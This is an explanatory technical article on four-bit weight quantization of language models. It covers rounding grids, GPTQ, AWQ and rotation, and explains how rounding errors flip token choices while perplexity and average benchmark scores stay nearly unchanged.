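# What language models lose when their weights are cut to four bits

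## What is int4 quantization, and what can it test?

Int4 quantization is a way of compressing a trained language model. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally take 16 bits of memory each. Int4 quantization replaces each weight with an integer that has at most 16 possible values, so it fits in four bits. This shrinks the model to roughly a third of its original size and often lets it run on a graphics card or laptop that could not hold the original. Engineers developed the technique to save memory and money, but it is also useful as an experiment. Rounding changes every compressed weight slightly and leaves the rest of the model alone, so the abilities that weaken afterwards may be the ones that depend on fine numerical detail.

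### From 16 bits to 16 levels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most of the computation is multiplying matrices by vectors. Within one layer, the operation is $y = Wx$, where $x$ is a list of numbers representing the text at that point in the network, $W$ is a matrix of weights, and $y$ goes on to the next layer. The numbers in $x$ and $y$, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same. In a dense model, every weight helps to process every token. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (Jørgensen, 2025), a review of quantization methods, reports that matrices like $W$ hold about 95 percent of the parameters in dense models with 6.7 billion parameters or more.

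Developers usually release weights in BF16 or FP16, two floating-point formats of 16 bits, and "full precision" here means that 16-bit version. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns and four bits allow 16. So few levels would be hopeless if they had to cover the whole network at once, because some parts of it have much larger weights than others. A quantizer therefore cuts each row of a matrix into groups, often of 128 weights, and gives each group its own scale $s$, the factor that turns stored integers back into weights. On a symmetric grid the integers run from −7 to 7, and

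$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{7}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q,$$

where $w$ is the original weight, $q$ the stored integer and $\hat{w}$ the weight that the model uses from then on.

For example, suppose a group has four weights: 0.12, −0.04, 0.31 and −0.70. The largest in absolute size is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.1. Dividing the weights by 0.1 gives 1.2, −0.4, 3.1 and −7, which round to 1, 0, 3 and −7. Multiplying back gives 0.1, 0, 0.3 and −0.7. No weight has moved by more than half a step (0.05), but −0.04 has become 0.

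If −0.70 is replaced with −2.8, an outlier, the scale becomes 0.4. The stored integers become 0, 0, 1 and −7, and the first three weights come back as 0, 0 and 0.4. The outlier is recovered exactly, but the larger scale rounds 0.12 to zero and increases 0.31 by almost a third, even though neither original weight changed. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) explains that small groups are used because a large weight coarsens the grid only for its own group.

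Some quantizers divide by 8 instead of 7. Others use an asymmetric grid, which splits the range between the group's smallest and largest weights into 15 steps and stores a zero point $z$, the integer that stands for zero, so that $\hat{w} = s(q - z)$. This would cut the step for the first toy group from 0.1 to about 0.067, but the gain is small for real weights because they mostly centre on zero. Liu, Zhao and Hu (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models*, measured the gain on a one-billion-parameter Llama model using perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss on running text (lower is better). With weights and activations both at 4 bits, an asymmetric grid for the weights lowered perplexity from 12.73 to 12.70. The same change for the activations lowered it to 11.8.

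The levels of int4 are evenly spaced. The 4-bit floating-point formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 have unevenly spaced levels, at 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6 times the scale. Each scale is shared among only 32 weights in MXFP4 and 16 in NVFP4. NF4 also has uneven levels, with all 16 placed to suit a bell-shaped distribution of weights.

### How many bits a "4-bit" file holds

Scales also take up memory. One 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits per weight, for a total of 4.125. For an asymmetric grid with $n$-bit weights in groups of $G$, *BitShare* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as $n + (16 + n)/G$, or 4.156 bits for int4 at the usual group size of 128. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes up 326 GB in FP16. It would need about 84 GB if every weight were stored at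 4.125 bits.

The files that people download are often larger than this arithmetic suggests. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) lists Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model with about 27 billion parameters, at 55 GB in BF16 and 17 GB in Q4_K_M, a popular "4-bit" format. That is about 4.9 bits per weight (17/55 of 16), almost one bit more than the label suggests. Q4_K_M is a format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, and a single file can mix several data types. For example, Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation describes using one type for the embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors, and another for the rest. A good mixture removes much of the error while making the file only slightly larger. For an older model, Llama 2 7B, llama.cpp's *quantize* page lists 4.84 bits per weight for Q4_K_M and 4.58 for the smaller Q4_K_S.

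| What the file stores | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
| 4-bit integers, one 16-bit scale per 128 weights | 4.125 |
| The same with a 4-bit zero point | 4.156 |
| The same with an 8-bit zero point | 4.188 |
| 4-bit integers, one 16-bit scale per 32 weights | 4.5 |
| Q4_K_S, Llama 2 7B | 4.58 |
| Q4_K_M, Llama 2 7B | 4.84 |
| Q4_K_M, Qwen3.8 27B (17 GB file) | about 4.9 |

Files of the same model can differ in size even when they have the same label. The Q4_K_M file on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* page is 17.77 GB, or about 5.2 bits per weight. A plain int4 version can be even larger. A model card on FriendliAI's *All quantizations of this model* page lists one with groups of 128 at 18.31 GB. That version keeps 27 of the model's 615 linear layers (the weight matrices) at BF16.

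Methods compared "at the same bit-width" may not use the same amount of storage. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) reports that SpQR, a quantizer that stores outliers separately, takes 4.12 bits at its nominal 3-bit setting once the scales, zero points and outliers are included. A fair comparison counts every stored component, and *CoS-VQ* (2026) gives a formula for doing so. Without that count, a "3-bit" model that appears to retain as much as a 4-bit one may contain just as many bits.

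### What to round, and when

Weight-only quantization to four bits is usually called W4A16, because the weights are stored at 4 bits and the activations stay at 16. As *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes, the software converts the integer weights back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying while the model runs. This adds some work, but when a model generates text for one or a few users, the slow step is fetching weights from memory, and 4-bit weights leave far fewer bits to fetch. Lin, Tang and colleagues measured a speed-up of more than three times over a common 16-bit implementation in *AWQ* (2023).

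Other schemes also round the activations, to 8 bits (W8A8) or even 4 (W4A4), so that the chip can multiply integers directly. This degrades the model much more, because activations have outliers that can exceed the typical value a hundredfold in some layers, and a single outlier makes the grid coarser for every value that shares its scale. Even with the best combination of techniques they tried, Liu and colleagues saw the perplexity of their one-billion-parameter model rise from 9.76 to 11.73 under W4A4, and its average accuracy on nine tasks fall from 54.8 to 49.1 percent. W4A16 is the cleaner choice for an experiment on what the weights contain, because it introduces error only in the weights, and that error is the same for every prompt, whereas the error from rounding activations depends on the input text.

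Quantization methods also differ in when they account for rounding. Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the weights of a finished model, with little or no further training. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding while the model is still learning. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the computer keeps a high-precision master copy of the weights but runs the model with their rounded values. Rounding has no useful gradient because its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the training procedure treats it as if it changed nothing when calculating updates to the master copy. Over many updates, the weights settle at values where rounding does less harm. Google released QAT versions of its Gemma 3 models in 2025 for this purpose. They are good products but poorly suited to testing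 the effect of rounding, because the extra training changes the underlying model, which the experiment should hold fixed.

Three PTQ methods recur throughout the literature:

- Round-to-nearest (RTN) moves each weight to the closest grid value, as in the toy example.
- GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those remaining to offset the error in the layer's output.
- AWQ rescales the weight channels that receive large activations, so that they lose less in rounding.

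The choice of quantizer can matter more than the number of bits. On OPT-175B, a large model from 2022, Frantar and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.34 at full precision, 8.37 with GPTQ at 4 bits and 10.54 with RTN at 4 bits. GPTQ at 3 bits gave 8.68, still far better than RTN at 4 bits. Int4 is a storage format, so every result about int4 also depends on the quantizer used.

### Precision as the only variable

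Post-training quantization (PTQ) can help show which abilities need many bits, because it lets an experimenter compare two copies of a model that differ only in precision. The copies share their training data, training objective and architecture, and the experimenter gives both the same prompts. If their scores differ by more than sampling noise, compression is the cause. Comparing a large model with a small one is a bad way to test this, because the two differ in the number of weights, and usually in training data and much else.

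Sampling noise is larger than many comparisons allow for. One benchmark that Migdał ran has 89 programming tasks. A model that passes 70 percent of them has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 60 to 79 percent, so the benchmark could easily miss a real five-point loss, and might show one that is only noise. Models that pick their tokens partly at random add more noise, since even the full-precision copy will not give identical answers twice. Both the full-precision and compressed copies therefore need repeated runs.

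Calibration is a subtler problem because it introduces new data, even though the model's training data stay fixed. GPTQ and AWQ both run sample text through the model to decide how to round its weights; Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from a collection of web pages. Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ may overfit its calibration text and distort what the model learned about other kinds of material. A drop in performance on legal questions, for example, might then reflect calibration text that contained no law.

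Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, avoids this by using plain rounding with no calibration text, arguing that GPTQ or AWQ would repair part of the damage he wanted to measure. He rounded all 154 public checkpoints (versions saved during training) of Pythia-160m, a small research model, and scored each on the same sample of text. Between step 70,000 and the last step, 143,000, the unrounded model's perplexity rose only slightly, from 33.7 to 35.3, but the increase in perplexity caused by int4 rounding grew from 11 percent to 517 percent. With 8-bit integers, the increase stayed below 1 percent throughout.

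The model is tiny by current standards, and there is no reason to expect a collapse of that size in a large one. But the comparison shows that two checkpoints with nearly equal scores at full precision can differ greatly in how much they depend on detail finer than 16 levels, which int4 can detect and an ordinary test cannot. The 8-bit control also helps catch errors. Its grid is about 18 times finer for the same range (127 steps from zero to the maximum, against 7), so a large loss that already appears at 8 bits suggests a faulty file or a wrong setting.

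The test establishes that quantization caused the damage. Whether the pattern of damage also shows where in the network an ability is located is a separate and harder question.

### What it means for a capability to survive

A claim that a capability "survives" at 4 bits may mean that the model gets the same score, gives the same answers, or reaches those answers by the same internal computation. A model can get the same score with different answers, and it can give the same answers by a different computation.

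Suppose the full-precision model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its int4 copy loses 60 of those answers but gains 50 that the original had wrong. The score falls by only one percentage point, to 69%, but 110 answers have changed between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls such changes flips, and reports them in compressed models whose accuracy was close to the original's. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) shows that the change in score depends only on the difference between answers gained and answers lost, so the score can stay the same however many answers flip. In this example, if each of the 110 flips were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the two totals would differ by ten or more in over a third of cases. The lower score is therefore little evidence that the int4 copy is weaker, though someone who relied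 on one of the 60 lost answers would still notice the change.

Requiring identical wording is too strict a test for longer answers. Migdał points out that a quantized model may paraphrase without losing quality, but that a single different token may also be a logical error.

Quantization never preserves the internal computation exactly, because it changes the weights. For the int4 version of Qwen3.8 27B described above, FriendliAI lists a mean relative error of 0.118, which means the typical difference between a rounded weight and its original is about 12 percent of the typical weight. This is close to the error we would expect from the grid spacing alone. If weights follow a bell curve, the largest of 128 is around 2.8 standard deviations from zero, which makes the step 0.4 standard deviations. An error spread evenly over a step has a root-mean-square size of the step divided by $\sqrt{12}$,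 or 0.115 standard deviations. The sensible question is whether the quantized model still uses the same mechanisms despite these errors.

KL divergence measures how far the quantized model's next-token probabilities are from the full-precision model's, and it can detect shifts too small to change any answer. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reviews a study by Proskurina and colleagues, which found that GPTQ at 4 bits lowers models' confidence in the correct answer, most of all where confidence was already low. But an answer can also change while the computation behind it stays almost intact. If the model's first and second choices had nearly equal scores (a small margin), a slight disturbance can swap them. Changed answers are therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is broken, and a mechanism may be damaged even when the answers stay the same. To check whether it is intact, a researcher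 has to compare activations inside the two networks.

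## How does a rounding error become a different answer?

A language model picks each token by comparing scores, so rounding changes an answer only when it changes which token scores highest. Rounding errors in the weights carry through the layers' multiplications and slightly shift the scores. The size of the shift depends on how coarse the rounding is, which weights changed and whether their errors cancel.

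### Each lost bit costs more than the last

Rounding to the nearest level moves a weight by at most half a step. If every error in that range is equally likely, the errors average zero and their variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12},$$

where $e$ is the error and $\Delta$ is the step, which on a symmetric grid equals the scale. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real models do spread roughly evenly over this range.

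A symmetric grid has 7 positive levels at 4 bits, 3 at 3 bits and 1 at 2 bits, so the step grows as bits are removed. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the error variance, also called error power, by $(7/3)^2 \approx 5.4$, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by another 9. The table extends the earlier estimate to other bit-widths. The estimate is again for 128 bell-curve weights, the largest of them 2.8 standard deviations from zero.

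| Bits | Positive levels | Step (standard deviations) | Typical error (standard deviations) | Error power relative to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.81 | 49 |

At 2 bits the formula is only approximate, because every weight smaller than half the maximum becomes zero, which is about 84 percent of the weights in this group. An asymmetric grid uses every level, so it loses a little less precision. Its 15 steps at 4 bits become 7 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits, and error power rises 4.6-fold with the first cut and 5.4-fold with the second.

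The damage to the model does not follow these ratios. On OPT-175B, Frantar and colleagues found that RTN's perplexity rose from 10.54 at 4 bits to about 7,300 at 3 bits, while GPTQ, using the same kind of grid, stayed close to full precision at 3 bits. The size of the weight errors cannot explain this gap, because RTN already gives every weight the smallest error the grid allows.

### Why equal errors do unequal harm

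The usual explanation starts from the loss $L$, the average penalty for the model's next-token predictions. Write all the weights as one long vector $w$ and the rounding errors as another vector $\delta$. For small errors,

$$L(w+\delta) - L(w) \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives whose entry $H_{ij}$ gives how fast the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes. Training drives the slopes towards zero, so most quantization methods assume $g^\top\delta$ is negligible and keep only the curvature term. *FP4DiT* (2025) states this assumption explicitly.

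The loss around a trained model is shaped something like a long valley, with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. Suppose the curvature is 100 across the valley and 1 along it. An error of 0.1 across the valley raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while the same error along the floor raises it by 0.005. A quantizer can therefore make large errors in flat directions without raising the loss much, as long as it keeps errors in steep directions small. In either direction, doubling an error quadruples the increase in loss, so error power is the natural measure.

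Most directions involve many weights at once, but RTN rounds each weight alone. It therefore ignores the off-diagonal entries of $H$, which describe how errors in two weights reinforce or cancel each other. *Up or Down?* (2020) used this argument to show that many ways of rounding beat rounding to nearest. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) illustrates it with 100 random roundings of the first layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, at 4 bits. Rounding to nearest gives the smallest error in the weights themselves, but accuracy clearly correlated with the curvature term.

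The expansion ranks errors better than it predicts the loss. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) moved a model's weights gradually from their original values to their rounded ones. The second-order estimate was accurate only near the original values, and over the first hundredth of the way, the gradient term alone was quite accurate. So the gradient is not really zero, and rounding makes it larger. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) points out that once a quantizer has rounded some columns of a matrix, the model is no longer at its minimum. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) applied the standard curvature-based repair to heavily compressed models and measured the further correction indicated by the gradient. This correction was larger than the repair in every layer, and more than ten times larger in most.

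Training reduces the average gradient of the loss over a huge body of text, but the gradient for a single question can still be steep. The same rounding can therefore raise the loss on some questions and lower it on others while barely changing the average. This would explain why compressed models lose some correct answers and gain others.

### GPTQ: making later weights absorb the error

The full Hessian of a model with billions of weights has billions of rows and columns, far too many to compute. GPTQ works on one layer at a time and replaces the model's loss with a local target, which is to keep the layer's output unchanged:

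$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lVert WX - \hat W X \rVert_2^2,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the layer's inputs on some calibration text. This error is exactly quadratic, and its Hessian is $H = 2XX^\top$. A large diagonal entry marks an input that is often strongly active. A large off-diagonal entry marks two inputs that tend to rise and fall together. Since $H$ contains no weights, every row of $W$ can use the same one.

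The procedure of Frantar and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Collect $X$, compute $H$, add a small constant to its diagonal (1 percent of the average diagonal value) for numerical stability, and invert it.
2. Round one column of weights to the nearest levels.
3. In each row, shift the weights that are still unrounded to offset the error just made. If $w_q$ is the rounded weight's old value and $\hat w_q$ its new one, the best shift is
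$$\delta_F = -\frac{w_q - \hat w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}.$$
4. Remove the finished column from the inverse Hessian and round the next column, whose weights now include the shift.
5. When a whole block of layers is done, pass the calibration text through the rounded block, so that the next block adapts to the inputs it will really receive.

For example, consider two weights, 0.12 and 0.24, on a grid with step 0.1, whose inputs are equally strong and have a correlation of 0.9. RTN rounds them to 0.1 and 0.2. GPTQ also rounds 0.12 to 0.1, but then adds 0.9 × 0.02 to the other weight, making it 0.258, which rounds to 0.3. This increases the second weight's error from 0.04 to 0.06. However, the squared error in the output is proportional to 0.00184 instead of 0.00344, a reduction of almost half, because the two weights' errors now have opposite signs and partly cancel when the correlated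 inputs are multiplied by the weights and summed.

An older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, searched at every step for the weight whose rounding would do the least harm. Frantar and colleagues found that any fixed order works almost as well in large layers. A fixed order lets all rows of weights share one sequence of inverse matrices, and a standard factorization (the Cholesky decomposition) computes the needed rows of those matrices in advance. These changes cut the time to quantize a 175-billion-parameter model to about four hours on a single graphics card. The method is weakest at the end of each row of weights, where few unrounded weights remain to compensate for the rounding error.

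GPTQ minimizes the error in each layer's output, which is only a proxy for the error in the model's predictions. Recent successors target the predictions more directly. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026), for example, restores the gradient term and, for the model's final block, minimizes the KL divergence from the original predictions.

### AWQ: finer steps for the channels that matter

If a weight's error is $e$ and its input is $x$, the output changes by $e \cdot x$. Weights that receive large activations therefore need the most accuracy, whatever their own size. Lin and colleagues showed this by quantizing OPT-6.7B to 3 bits. Round-to-nearest (RTN) quantization raised the model's perplexity from 10.86 at full precision to 23.54. Keeping the 1 percent of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits reduced it to 11.39, while keeping the 1 percent with the largest weights reduced it only to 22.37.

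Keeping a few channels at 16 bits slows down the hardware, so AWQ rescales them instead, which gives most of the same benefit. It multiplies an important channel's weights by a factor $c$ before rounding and divides the matching activation by $c$. Without rounding, the two operations would cancel exactly. Rounding still changes each weight by about the same amount, but that error is now multiplied by an activation $c$ times smaller.

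In the earlier toy group (0.12, −0.04, 0.31 and −0.70, with a step of 0.1), plain rounding turned −0.04 into 0. If AWQ doubles that weight first, −0.08 rounds to −0.1. Halving the activation then makes the effective weight −0.05, so the error falls from 0.04 to 0.01. This is a larger reduction than average, since doubling halves the error on average. The other three weights are unaffected because −0.70 still sets the step. A factor of 20 would turn −0.04 into −0.8, which would become the group's largest weight and increase the step, so the other weights would be rounded more coarsely.

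A moderate factor therefore works best. In the OPT-6.7B test, doubling the important channels gave a perplexity of 11.92, but quadrupling them gave 12.36. AWQ sets each channel's factor to its average activation raised to a power $\alpha$, tries 20 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and keeps the one with the smallest output error. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives why an intermediate power works best. A factor of $c$ divides the channel's own error variance by $c^2$, but scaling also starts to do harm once the scaled weight exceeds the group's maximum.

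### Rotation: spreading an outlier over many channels

Rotation tackles outliers directly, by mixing channels before rounding so that none stands out. For an orthogonal matrix $O$, which changes directions but not lengths, $O^\top O$ is the identity, so

$$Wx = (WO^\top)(Ox).$$

The layer still computes the same function, but the quantizer now rounds $WO^\top$ and, if it also compresses activations, $Ox$. A common choice for $O$ is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. The 4 × 4 version turns the list (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The sum of squares is still 64, but the largest entry is half as big, which halves the rounding step. In a layer with 4,096 channels, a single outlier shrinks by a factor of 64.

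How much this helps depends on the number format. Liu and colleagues tested it on their one-billion-parameter Llama model with weights and activations at 4 bits, using GPTQ throughout. The figures are perplexities, and the full-precision model's is 9.76.

| Format | Weights sharing one scale | Scaling only | Rotation and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | a whole channel | 134.85 | 11.80 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 13.24 | 12.37 |
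| NVFP4 | 16 | 10.97 | 11.04 |

Rotation improves INT4 a lot, helps MXFP4 a little and does nothing for NVFP4. But the formats in this comparison also differ in group size. In the same study, INT4 with groups of 16 reached 11.47 with GPTQ and no rotation. Most of rotation's benefit to INT4 therefore comes from compensating for coarse scales, which small groups do about as well. A weight-only int4 model with groups of 128 has less to gain from rotation, since it also keeps the outlier-prone activations at 16 bits.

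Rotation can do harm when groups are small. *FLAMIA* (2026), a study of low-precision attention, explains that NVFP4's fine scales already isolate an outlier, and rotation spreads it into every group. For MXFP4, the effect seems to depend on how widely the rotation mixes values. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues rotated across all channels of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and perplexity worsened from 8.27 with RTN to 10.34 with random rotations and 10.40 with learned ones. When rotation stays inside blocks of 16 or 32 values, *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) reports accuracy gains of about 0.9 to 1.1 percent when it is combined with GPTQ or a related method, Qronos. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* notes this contrast between global and block rotation but does not explain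 it.

### What the calibration text decides

GPTQ and AWQ use calibration text to estimate which errors do the most damage. In GPTQ, that text determines $X$ and therefore the whole Hessian. If a certain kind of input never occurs in the sample, the matching entries of $XX^\top$ are small, and the method can push error onto those weights while barely raising the error it measures. The model's output then suffers when somebody gives it that kind of input. AWQ takes less from the sample, mainly the average size of each channel's activations, so it has less opportunity to overfit.

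Lin and colleagues compared the two methods using medical abstracts from PubMed and office emails from Enron, again with OPT-6.7B at 3 bits. They calibrated on one collection and measured perplexity on both.

| Calibration text | Test text | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | PubMed | 32.48 | 32.56 |
| Enron | PubMed | 34.81 | 33.16 |
| Enron | Enron | 45.52 | 44.57 |
| PubMed | Enron | 50.41 | 45.07 |

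A mismatch worsened GPTQ's score by 2.3 to 4.9 points and AWQ's by 0.5 to 0.6. These figures come from AWQ's own developers, who tested an old model at a bit-width where models are more fragile, but the direction is as expected from the mathematics.

### From a disturbed score to a different token

After the last layer, the model has a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to $e^{z_i}$, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Only differences matter. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) gives the exact condition: the top token $a$ stays on top as long as, for every rival $j$,

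$$z_a - z_j > \Delta z_j - \Delta z_a,$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change that quantization makes to a score. The rival's gain on the leader has to exceed the original gap.

For the closest rival, that gap is the margin $m$. Many thousands of small rounding errors contribute to the disturbance of $m$, so a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ is a reasonable first model of it. The probability of a flip is then

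$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Take $\sigma = 0.3$. At a margin of 0.2, where the leading token is only 1.2 times as likely as its rival, the formula gives $\Phi(-0.67)$, or about 25 percent. At a margin of 0.6 the figure is about 2 percent. At a margin of 3, where the leader is 20 times as likely, the noise would have to reach ten standard deviations, which practically never happens.

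If the noise in the scores grows in proportion to the weight error, going from 4 bits to 3 raises $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.7. The formula then predicts that a token with a margin of 0.2, which already flipped often at 4 bits, flips 39 percent of the time. For a margin of 1, the flip rate rises from about 0.04 percent to nearly 8 percent. Many of the new flips are therefore in choices that were safe at 4 bits.

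Several tests support this picture, though none fits it perfectly. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two models that fill in text in parallel instead of from left to right, with weights and activations at 4 bits. Where the margin was below 0.1, 47 percent of choices flipped in one model and 51 percent in the other. With $\sigma$ fitted to the data, the curve differed from the observed flip rates by less than one percentage point on average. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested reward models, which score responses for use in training. In 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9 percent of flips occurred at margins below $2\sigma$.

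The bell curve worked less well for language models that judge which of two answers is better. For one three-billion-parameter judge, rounded to int4 with RTN, *The Vulnerability Window* predicted flips in 23.6 percent of comparisons and observed 37.6 percent. Many of the extra flips occurred at margins of three to five $\sigma$, where the formula predicts almost none. The assumption that the noise has zero mean can also fail. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which tested a small decision-making model, rounding added scatter and also shifted all margins downward, by 0.02 at 8 bits and by 1.23 at 3 bits. A systematic shift is more worrying than noise because it does not average out over many questions. Experiments that inject random noise of matched size into the activations can help distinguish such a shift from noise.

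### One changed token and everything after it

A model adds each token it chooses to its input before choosing the next. Once the int4 copy picks a different token from the original, the two models are continuing different texts, so later differences between them no longer come from rounding error alone. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) shows this in a sample response. The 16-bit and 4-bit models gave nearly identical probabilities for most tokens, but at a few positions the top two candidates were almost tied, and a switch between them changed the rest of the response.

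Researchers measure flips by feeding both copies the same text and comparing their top-ranked next token at every position. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a very mild compression, 5.7 bits per weight, and found different choices at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9 percent. If flips occurred independently at that rate, about one response in seven would reach 100 tokens without a change. The rate can be much higher at 4 bits. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* reports flips at 8.3 percent of positions in grade-school mathematics text and 12.7 percent in Wikipedia text for Qwen3-32B in NVFP4.

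Flips concentrate where the model is uncertain. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that the error accumulated inside the network did not predict where outputs diverged, but the margins differed about 150-fold between positions that diverged and those that did not. Uncertainty also matters when a model samples tokens at random instead of always taking the top one. Suppose the noise lowers one of two candidates' scores by 0.3 relative to the other. That candidate's probability would fall from 99 percent to 98.7 percent, or from 50 percent to 43 percent if the two had started out equally likely. This is why divergence between the copies rises with uncertainty. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 between the two.

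How serious a flip is depends on why the model was uncertain. A model may give similar probabilities to "but" and "however", where either word is fine, or to two dates because it barely learned the right one. Dutta and colleagues found that margins on a multiple-choice test were smaller on average when the full-precision model was wrong, so many flips change answers that were already wrong. But a correct answer with a small margin can flip just as easily, and so can a digit in the middle of a calculation.

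## Why do perplexity and average scores hide damage?

Developers usually judge a quantized model by its perplexity and its average score on a few benchmarks. Both can stay almost the same while many of the model's answers change. Perplexity mostly reflects how well the model predicts ordinary words, and in an average score, newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Most benchmarks also contain few of the rare cases that quantization damages most.

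### Ordinary words dominate perplexity

Perplexity is based on the average loss over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict. In 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article, perhaps five complete a fact that few other texts mention. Suppose quantization cuts the probability of each of those five to about a seventh, which adds 2 to the loss on each. The average loss then rises by 5 × 2/1,000 = 0.01, which raises perplexity by about 1 percent. A model could therefore lose much of its rare knowledge with little change in perplexity.

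Changes can also cancel. Dutta and colleagues plotted how compression changed the log-probability of each token in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the changes looked like symmetric noise. Noise of that kind leaves the average where it was, however large the noise is. They offer this as an analogy and are unsure how closely it describes real compression. A result from Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, is at least consistent with it. Rounding the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits improved its perplexity but degraded 18.7 percent of its active features. (The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into components that researchers can often interpret.)

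Perplexity still carries information about damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small models could still define rare words after compression to about 2 bits. Across nine models, the rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions was 0.96. But two models with the same perplexity signal differed twelvefold in their losses, and the worse one lost 43.6 percent of its definitions. Perplexity can also rank compression methods incorrectly. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models on financial tasks, it ranked the methods correctly for classification but not for questions about numbers, where GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but gave worse answers.

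### Gains cancel losses

Dutta and colleagues made answer flips a standard concern in 2024. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models with six quantization schemes and tested them on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their count excludes questions where one wrong answer replaced another. Including those on multiple-choice tests would raise the count by 20 to 40 percent.

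Gains nearly match losses, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one, because wrong answers have smaller margins and so change more often. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, 4-bit GPTQ changed 9.3 percent of Llama 2 7B's right answers and 15.3 percent of its wrong ones. At those rates, if the original model got half of 1,000 questions right, the 4-bit copy would lose about 47 right answers and change about 77 wrong ones. If between a third and a half of those 77 landed on the correct option, it would gain 26 to 38 right answers. Accuracy would fall by only one or two points, although 70 to 85 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

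Gains and losses can cancel almost completely in an average score. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list. On 31,275 questions, 436 of the Q4_K_M version's answers were worse than the original's and about 430 were better, so the number of correct answers fell by only six.

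Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, criticize the flip metric because some flips have nothing to do with compression. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, so the same model can answer differently on different hardware or in a different batch of requests. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this effect on 2,400 questions, using Clef and a related nine-billion-parameter model. Restarting the server, switching software, changing the batch size or swapping one low-level routine changed between 0 and 0.92 percent of choices. A common 8-bit format, Q8_0, changed 0.88 percent in the smaller model and 1.04 percent in the larger, close to the top of that range. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M changed 5.79 and 3.50 percent, so most flips at 4 bits in these models come from quantization.

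Whether flips matter to a user depends on the task. Dutta and colleagues call a flip only a warning, since it may never cause visible damage in a particular use. They also had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in two-turn conversations out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at full precision, 6.80 with 4-bit GPTQ and 6.94 with AWQ. The 13-billion-parameter model lost less than 0.1 with either method.

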